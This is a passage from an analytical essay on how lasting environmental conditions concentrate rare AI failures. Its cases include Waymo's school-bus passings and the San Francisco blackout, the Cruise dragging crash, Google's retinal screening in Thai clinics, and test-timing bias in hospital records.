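These systems assist a human driver, who remains responsible for braking, so the results do not carry over directly to a driverless taxi with lidar. They also come from only three car models. The motoring organization AAA ran separate tests, and its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found large improvements since 2019. The cars avoided an impact in 60 percent of nighttime runs, up from zero. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day. At night its effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

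Most drivers rarely see a pedestrian in reflective strips, but a road worker on a night shift wears them every time they step near traffic. This is a clear case of concentration, and the work rules that cause it are lasting. It is less certain that the manufacturers treated the situation as rare, because a poor result doesn't show whether they considered it and accepted the risk, or tried to solve it and failed. If they never thought of it, the first condition is met as well. The Subaru's results do show that the problem could be solved with the technology of the time.

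In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (2017), the inclusive design researcher Treviranus illustrates the same pattern with a friend named Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backward with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and sometimes follows a path that seems erratic. People misread him too, and at intersections he risks having a well-meaning stranger grab the chair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk.

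In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura (2022) retells how a researcher, whom other accounts identify as Treviranus, showed a driving model images of a friend, a woman who travels this way. The model failed to recognize her as a person, and its output was to proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. Moura calls this anecdotal evidence, and it should be treated as no more than that. The retelling doesn't name the model or give the number of trials.

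Someone who travels backward does so at every intersection, every day, so a model that can't recognize this movement will keep failing the same person. This argument doesn't depend on the simulation. Moura argues that treating disabled people as edge cases all but guarantees unequal treatment. Collecting more examples would help, but Moura warns that disabled people already face too much surveillance and that detailed data about their disabilities could expose them to discrimination.

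### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. On an undivided road, this applies in both directions. These encounters make up a small part of any car's trips over a year, but the same bus returns to the same corner every school day because it follows the school timetable.

A yearly average of how often a fleet meets school buses is misleading because the buses follow the school timetable. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district gave the relevant hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Over about 180 school days, those hours make up roughly 17 percent of the year. If a fleet drives evenly around the clock and meets all its school buses in those hours, it meets them during that time at about six times its average rate for the year.

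Waymo had not ignored school buses. Its cars could stop for them, and they also had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles," such as public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this feature came to interfere with stopping:

1. A car slowed down or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what nearby vehicles were about to do. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, had changed the method for these predictions.
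3. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off to clear the way, while the bus was still showing its signals.

According to Waymo, the priority-vehicle feature had existed earlier without causing this behavior. The first event it traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no garage visits, because Waymo owns the cars and had already updated them. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

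The local counts were higher than Waymo's 12. Austin ISD's letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, or about one and a half a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six more. The gap could mean that some passings never led to a citation, or that some had a different cause.

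Five of Austin's cases came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that an update was in place. Some cars did not receive the update until November 17, which weakens these cases as evidence against it. But the assurance was premature, and the district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours until it could guarantee compliance.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already opened an investigation in October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). After the district's letter, Topka, the director of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall.

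Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports the company's claim that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling these encounters. Its chief safety officer also cited a low overall rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, though an overall rate is weak evidence about one situation at particular hours. Waymo has restricted its service in other cases. In 2026 it tightened its weather limits after a fault involving flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026) and restricted freeway driving after another involving closed construction zones (NHTSA).

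### When the remote adviser was wrong

The passings continued, and Austin had counted 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). By then the NTSB had begun its own investigation. One case the NTSB examined had a different cause from the fault the recall addressed.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly. It then sent a query to a remote adviser in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. Remote advisers answer such queries but don't steer the car. The adviser answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence in a preliminary account.

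Correcting the priority-vehicle feature wouldn't have prevented this. The software was unsure about the case and referred it to a human adviser, who was supposed to catch errors but introduced one. The NTSB's account gives no sign that the adviser was overloaded. Overload is a separate danger when many cars need help at once.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Three passed while the Waymo car was waiting, a fourth went by before the adviser replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past. Human drivers break this rule too, so a fair comparison would need the share of encounters in which each kind of driver breaks it. Waymo says its cars do better than people. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety engineer Koopman says they do perhaps ten times worse, which he describes as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Waymo's claim needs the same caution without the underlying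 counts.

Koopman also explains that so many reports came from Austin because school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, the reports depended on somebody seeing the car and filming it. In a city with neither cameras nor alert bystanders, Waymo cars could have passed school buses just as often without anyone reporting it. Koopman adds that if the fault was new in the fall of 2025, Waymo had driven its earlier millions of miles with different software, so those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

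In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, which covered 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The passings therefore continued, but this doesn't show that they became more frequent, because the period after the update was much longer than the two months before it, and the fleet's mileage may have changed.

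Waymo has responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to record the passing and the police to act on it. A count of passings per school-bus encounter during school weeks would be better evidence than either side's figures.

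The school-bus failures easily meet two of the three conditions, because the timetable is lasting and concentrates encounters at certain corners and hours. The first condition is harder to meet. Waymo had designed for stopped school buses, so on the most natural description it had not set the situation aside. A narrower description, such as "a stopped bus that the software predicts is about to move," would probably qualify, but that category comes from an explanation written after the failures. The recall fault is therefore better understood as a rise in the conditional failure rate, which led to weekly failures because of the timetable. The January case may be closer to the definition if Waymo assumed that confusing buses would be rare enough to leave to a remote adviser, but the public record doesn't show what it assumed.

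### Other drivers

School hours also change how parents drive. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Several cars were double-parked for morning drop-off. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind one of them toward the school, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Any designer of city driving software would consider the risk of a child emerging from behind a parked car. But parents near a school create that hazard every morning by parking where they block the view, so an estimate of its frequency based on ordinary streets would be too low. This case would meet the definition only if Waymo had relied on such an estimate, and no public evidence shows that it did.

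Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. The NTSB found that another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. Since this is the usual kind of crash for a fleet like this, a sensible designer will decide in advance what the car should do after being hit. After a sideswipe, it should often pull over so that it doesn't block traffic.

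Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after certain kinds of crashes. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

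Better software might not have prevented the Cruise car from hitting the woman, because very little time passed between the other car hitting her and the Cruise car reaching her. But the Cruise car did not have to pull over afterwards. Exponent, the engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

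This is arguably an environment-generated tail, because reckless drivers and crowded crossings are lasting features of a downtown, and a fleet that works there at night will encounter their consequences more often than an average car. But one crash can't establish the pattern that the third condition requires. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 10 million miles a year would then have one every one to ten years. The estimate gives no reason to think that such crashes come in clusters or keep happening to the same people.

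On the available evidence, the Cruise collision does not meet the definition. That could change if crash records showed that second impacts cluster at particular intersections or are much more common downtown than Cruise assumed. Even described more generally, as "a person is under the car after a collision," the event would still be rare per mile.

Having somebody under the car would not be rare among collisions with pedestrians, however, and the pullover rule applied only after a collision. A designer deciding whether the car should move at that point needs to know how often somebody is underneath it after it hits something. Averaging in all the miles without a collision makes that risk look negligible. Van Eikema Hommes's advice to rate a hazard on severity alone when there are no valid statistics would also have led the designer to keep the car still until the software or a person had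 established that nobody was under it.

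## One event that creates many rare cases at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At some dark traffic signals, Waymo's rule was to keep a car still until a person had checked the situation. That is cautious for one car, but hundreds were in the area. Their requests came in faster than the remote staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked traffic and one another.

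The power cut triggered many rare cases at once, like the siren test in the phone-line example. Dark traffic signals are usually rare and spread over the year, unlike school buses, which return to the same corners every morning. When the grid fails, many signals go dark at the same time.

### How the cars came to wait

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, Waymo (2026) said the answer usually comes quickly. The confirmation rule dates from the early days of the service, and Waymo believes it worked well in smaller outages.

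The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. |
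| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire. Ten minutes later, the dispatcher is still on hold. |
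| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

According to Waymo, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, meaning that the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to confuse stops with cars, since at most 829 cars were involved.

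Dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Waymo attributes some to erratic drivers, heavier traffic and routine delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also points out that confirming whether a car needed help requires reviewing that stop individually. Dividing the total by the 7,000 signals crossed therefore wouldn't give a failure rate. If every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been roughly one for every four or five signals crossed. The true ratio is lower, but the published figures don't show how much lower. However, stops in traffic jams caused by the power cut still share a trigger with stops at dark signals.

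The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

One ordinary Saturday is a weak baseline, and people are more likely to notice a stalled car at a jammed intersection than on a quiet street. But staff busy with emergencies recorded only some of what they saw. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. The SFMTA concedes it is hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. The blocked ambulance and fire crews are stronger evidence than the total because dispatch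 records link each of them to a particular car.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Before Waymo gave its own explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits a shortage of timely answers much better than a lost connection.

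### An illustration of the queue

The numbers in this illustration are invented because the real ones are not public. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Suppose 20 assistants each take half a minute to handle a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 30 requests arrive per minute, independently of one another. Erlang C, the standard formula for this kind of queue, gives an average wait of about one second. Chance alone would produce a minute with 60 requests about once in two years, and would almost never sustain that rate for 15 minutes. A manager looking at these figures would conclude that 20 assistants were plenty.

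Then the power fails, and 60 requests arrive every minute:

requests waiting = (60 − 40) × minutes since the surge began

wait for a new request = requests waiting ÷ 40

After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting and a new one waits 7.5 minutes. Requests per minute have only doubled, but the wait is several hundred times as long because the line grows throughout the surge. The assistants can handle up to 40 requests a minute with little delay, and the line grows whenever requests arrive faster than that.

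Each waiting request also means a stopped car, which may block another car. If every 20 stopped cars cause one additional request a minute, about 440 requests will be waiting after 15 minutes, and a new one will wait about 11 minutes. The growth is limited because the fleet has a finite number of cars and a waiting car sends no new requests.

The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. If one robotaxi is blocking another and an assistant clears the rear car first, that car still can't move. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the power cut, and warned that bad queue management can make delays compound beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He thinks this is difficult to fix in a system that treats each car as independent.

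The wait continues after the surge ends. If requests fell back to 30 a minute when 300 were already waiting, the assistants would reduce the line by only 10 a minute and need half an hour to clear it. A similar delay may help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. But people may also have reported stopped cars late, and the cars still had to park or return to their depots through the same streets.

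There are two ways to shorten the line. Thirty assistants could just keep pace with 60 requests a minute. Or, if the cars requested confirmation half as often, requests would fall back to 30 a minute and 20 assistants would be enough again.

Waymo's fixes mostly take the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which prepares the cars for dark signals and reduces the number of requests. The assistants had been answering nearly the same question at one intersection after another, and knowing that a district has no power helps at every signal in it. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner.

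These changes address the cause the company described, but they depend on someone marking the right area quickly. A wrong mark would also give every car in the region the same wrong information, whereas a mistaken assistant misleads one car at a time.

More staff could help as well. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, who told a city hearing in March that the company analyzes demand for requests in detail and can add assistants to match. That analysis would help in a blackout only if it accounted for blackouts. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars. That might be enough if the cars requested help only occasionally, but Waymo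 has not published how often they do.

### Safeguards that fail together

A safeguard looks strongest when engineers test it with one car. Suppose a car needs confirmation at 1 dark signal in 10, and on an ordinary day the answer takes more than two minutes for 1 request in 1,000. If these chances are independent, they multiply:

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 long stop in 10,000 dark signals

During the imaginary surge, a new request waits 7.5 minutes, so every request takes more than two minutes. The rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, although the software in the car is the same. Engineers testing one car with an idle assistant would keep measuring 1 in 10,000 however often they repeated the test, because a single car never has to wait while the assistant helps other cars.

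Waymo had another safeguard, a hotline that police, firefighters and dispatchers could call about a stuck car. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted the company directly.

The hotline was not an independent backup, because the same power cut increased the work of the remote assistants, the hotline staff and the people trying to reach them. SFCTA reports that Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed answers on the hotline. Dispatchers were short of time too, because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. The fire department's calls rose by 58 percent over 24 hours.

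The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, during another city emergency. Dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. The SFMTA doesn't describe what caused that failure, so it may have had little in common with December's. But it gave Waymo six months' notice that its hotline could be unreachable during an emergency.

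The power cut fits the definition of an environment-generated tail fairly well, and the rare cases clearly clustered. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals, but it called the combination of circumstances on December 20 "a novel challenge," and it had set its confirmation rule when it was dealing with smaller outages. The least certain condition is that a lasting feature of the city produces such days, since one large power cut doesn't establish how often the grid will fail on that scale. Still, there had been smaller outages, and a major earthquake in San Francisco would probably darken signals over an even wider area.

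### Other mass stoppages in 2026

Some events that create many rare cases at once are scheduled in advance. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's online incident register. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reports that cars without charge blocked traffic.

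A car's battery normally holds enough charge to get it through a delay. But if one jam delays dozens of cars for hours, many of them can run low at the same time, and the tow trucks have to get through the same jam. The fireworks happen every year, so they are easier to anticipate than a substation fire. The accounts don't include the number of cars that left the area without help, so it is unclear how well the fleet coped overall.

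On the evening of March 31, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. The trigger seems to have come from inside the system, as police attributed the outage to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the suspected failure set off safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

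If the police are right, no feature of the city caused this event, so it was not an environment-generated tail. It still shows that the same shared weakness can arise without a weather or grid problem. Stopping is a sensible response for one car with a fault, but 100 cars stopping at once are a hazard to everyone else on the road.

Waymo had advance warning of a later event, a storm approaching the Bay Area. It reduced its fleet and then paused service at about 11 a.m. on November 18, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. The disruption was much smaller than in the December blackout, but the comparison is weak because a flood presents different problems, and fewer cars on the road would mean fewer stops even if nothing else had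 improved.

### Floods and construction zones

Earlier in 2026, Waymo had recalled its driving software after an incident on a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems but describes only that incident. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car but did not stop it.

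One event led to the recall of all 3,791 cars in the affected fleet because the others could make the same mistake. This shared fault also makes a storm more dangerous than separate encounters with water, since heavy rain can flood many roads in an afternoon and the cars may respond to all of them in the same way. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

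The construction-zone recall contains actual clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 systems, gives the following dates:

- On April 11, there was one event in Phoenix in which a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone.
- On April 19, there were five more events of this kind in Phoenix.
- On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

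Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how its cars handled closures. It imposed new restrictions after the Bay Area events, which it attributed to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It began installing an update in mid-June and returning to freeways on June 25.

Twelve of the 13 listed events happened on two days. This would be very unlikely if the cars had been making unrelated mistakes at a constant rate over those five weeks. The events on each day therefore probably had something in common, such as a closure on a busy route or traffic that pushed one car after another toward the same cones. An engineer who finds five failures on one date should look for that shared condition before treating them as five separate problems.

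The clusters don't show how often the software failed when it encountered a closure. The recall report would list five events if five cars reached closed ramps in Phoenix on April 19 and all five drove in, but also if 500 cars reached them and 495 turned away. The failure rate would be 100 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

For the same reason, the dates can't show whether the software got worse or the cars encountered more roadworks. Five failures could come from a busy weekend of roadworks, with the software failing at the same low rate as in previous months, or from a faulty update on a day with no more roadworks than usual. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know how many closures the cars encountered each day, including those they handled correctly, and which software version each car was running, but the report gives neither. It also mentions "other events"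 that Waymo considered in May, so the 13 may not be the full count.

Waymo's remedy covers both possibilities. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Other changes help the company identify planned closures in advance, so its cars encounter them less often. Cars that enter a zone anyway can now get more remote assistance. The extra assistance is reasonable for one lost car, but it gives the remote assistants another kind of request that may arrive in batches. If one closure misleads seven cars, all seven may need help within minutes.

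### What regulators can count

The California Public Utilities Commission has not ruled on how to prevent another mass stoppage. In January, Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's current rulemaking, while the city asked the Commission to take up disaster planning early. In August, Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, according to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Staff had first asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and found its answer responsive.

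San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the power cut as evidence that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for road safety. The approval is therefore weak evidence that Waymo has solved the problem. In September, a commissioner proposed the first decision in the rulemaking, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Its five topics include airports and the reinstatement of suspended permits, but not mass stoppages. It has no legal force without a vote, which could happen on October 8 at the earliest.

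The DMV had acted sooner. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes its rules of April 28, which require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet if public safety requires it. The 30-second limit would have prohibited the long waits on Waymo's hotline, but a company can only meet it in a blackout if it has enough staff for a surge of calls.

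The rules also require companies to report immobilized vehicles. Before the rules, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must report how long each car was stopped and whether several cars from the same manufacturer were immobilized at the same time, which will let regulators see clusters. They must also report their total miles, so regulators can compare the number of immobilizations with the distance driven.

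But a car only counts as immobilized if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so San Francisco's power cut would have produced roughly 63 reports at most, leaving out the other 1,530 or so stops. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes before an assistant answered would not appear. The Public Utilities Commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential and released the December total voluntarily. Even if both sets of data were public, total miles would not show how many dark signals or closed ramps the cars had encountered.

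## Clinics, hospital records and changing patient flows

Conditions less dramatic than a power cut can make unusual cases routine in clinics and hospitals. Examples include poor lighting in an examination room, a habit of drawing blood at a certain hour, and a month in which surgeons cancel most of their operations. Hospitals also record much more about their patients than cities record about traffic signals that lose power, so researchers can often count the cases a model handled correctly as well as its failures.

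### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness if not treated in time. Thai clinics screen for this condition, diabetic retinopathy, by photographing the retina. Before the clinics had AI, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied one or two weeks later. Google developed a deep-learning model that could read a photograph while the patient was still at the clinic.

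In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses began using a deep learning system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched screenings and interviewed nurses. A parallel study measured the model's accuracy.

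The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold, to avoid unreliable results from poor images. This is sensible for a single blurred photograph, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8 to 39 percent, which probably reflects differences between clinics.

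Under the study's original rules, anyone with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they lost time retaking or editing images. The model ran on remote servers, so slow internet delayed results even for good photographs. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

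The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of images rejected. Suppose a patient needs a usable photograph of each eye and the model rejects one photograph in five. If rejections always come in pairs, 20 percent of patients leave without a full result, but if they occur independently, 36 percent do (1 − 0.8²).

The main difference between the laboratory and the clinic was that the model received many more dark photographs in the clinic. The published accounts give no sign that it treated a dark photograph differently in Chiang Mai than it would have elsewhere. Google could have discovered the higher number before launch by asking each clinic to take 100 photographs on ordinary mornings and running them through the quality check, with no consequences for the patients. If a clinic's true rejection rate is 21 percent, a sample of 100 will contain fewer than ten rejections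 only about one time in a thousand. Timing some uploads during the busiest hour would have revealed the slow connections.

The rejections fit the definition of an environment-generated tail well. The rooms and the patient numbers were lasting features of the clinics, and they produced poor images every working day. No public document gives the rejection rate that Google expected, but the actual rate was different enough that the researchers changed the rules once they saw it. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

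The model itself later performed well. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients as they came in for screening at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It caught 91.4 percent of the cases that threatened a patient's vision, while regional specialists reading the same images caught 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the people without such disease. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. A commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), pointed out that slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated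 solutions.

The 2020 findings describe an early version of the service, which has since grown a great deal. Google reports that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. It has also licensed the model to a company called Perceptra, aiming to support about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years. These figures count screenings, not rejections, so they can't show how far the clinics have solved the problem.

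### What the timing of a test reveals

A blood test appears in a patient's record only if somebody ordered it, and doctors order tests based on what they suspect. The record therefore reflects those suspicions, along with the hospital's opening hours, shift changes and habits.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals had seen in the year from July 2005, and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing of the order did, including the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. They adjusted for age, sex and race throughout.

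Their main example is the white blood cell count, which infections and some other diseases can push outside the normal range. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4 percent survived for three years, compared with 91.4 percent of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the order itself is a bad sign even when the result is normal. Repeat tests show the same effect. Of the patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9 percent survived, compared with 95.3 percent of those with a high count after a gap of at least a year.

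For 233 of the 272 tests, the existence of an order was associated with survival. An order usually meant a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests it meant a lower one. These included cholesterol tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. For 174 of the 272 tests, the result or the timing improved the prediction of survival, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

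Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models to show what can go wrong when an analyst feeds raw records into a model. A good clinical model would also include diagnoses, drugs and smoking, and might depend less on timing. Some blood values also vary over the day for biological reasons. But the study shows that timing carries information a model can use, and rewarding accurate predictions in training does nothing to discourage a model from using it.

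A model that learns from the timing of tests can fail at a hospital with different habits. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain test at 4 a.m. only when they are worried about a patient. They order 40 a night, and ten of these patients get worse, so a model trained there will associate a 4 a.m. test with a 25 percent risk. At another hospital, nurses draw blood from all 400 patients at 4 a.m. to have results ready for the morning round, and ten patients get worse. A model that relied only on the hour would predict 100. A real model would also use the test results, so its error would be smaller, but it would still overestimate the risk.

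Night-time tests on patients nobody is worried about were rare in the first hospital's data, but the other hospital runs hundreds every night, so this is a change in exposure. An analyst who defined the situation only as "a test at 4 a.m." would instead see a change in the conditional failure rate, because the share of false alarms would rise from 30 in 40 to 390 in 400. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the first, narrower one is more useful because it points to the nurses' routine as the cause.

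The new hospital could discover this before launch by grouping its own past tests by hour and calculating what share of patients later got worse. In this case, it would find 2.5 percent where the model had learned to expect 25 percent. Engineers could also hide the test results from the model and leave only the order times. If the predictions barely changed, the model would be relying mostly on testing routines.

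Developers can make the problem worse through their choice of training records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whom anesthetists had rated severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated healthy. A developer who keeps only patients with many results will therefore discard healthy people disproportionately. A patient with two blood tests in five years then looks like an outlier in the training data, even if a neighborhood clinic routinely sees such patients.

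### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

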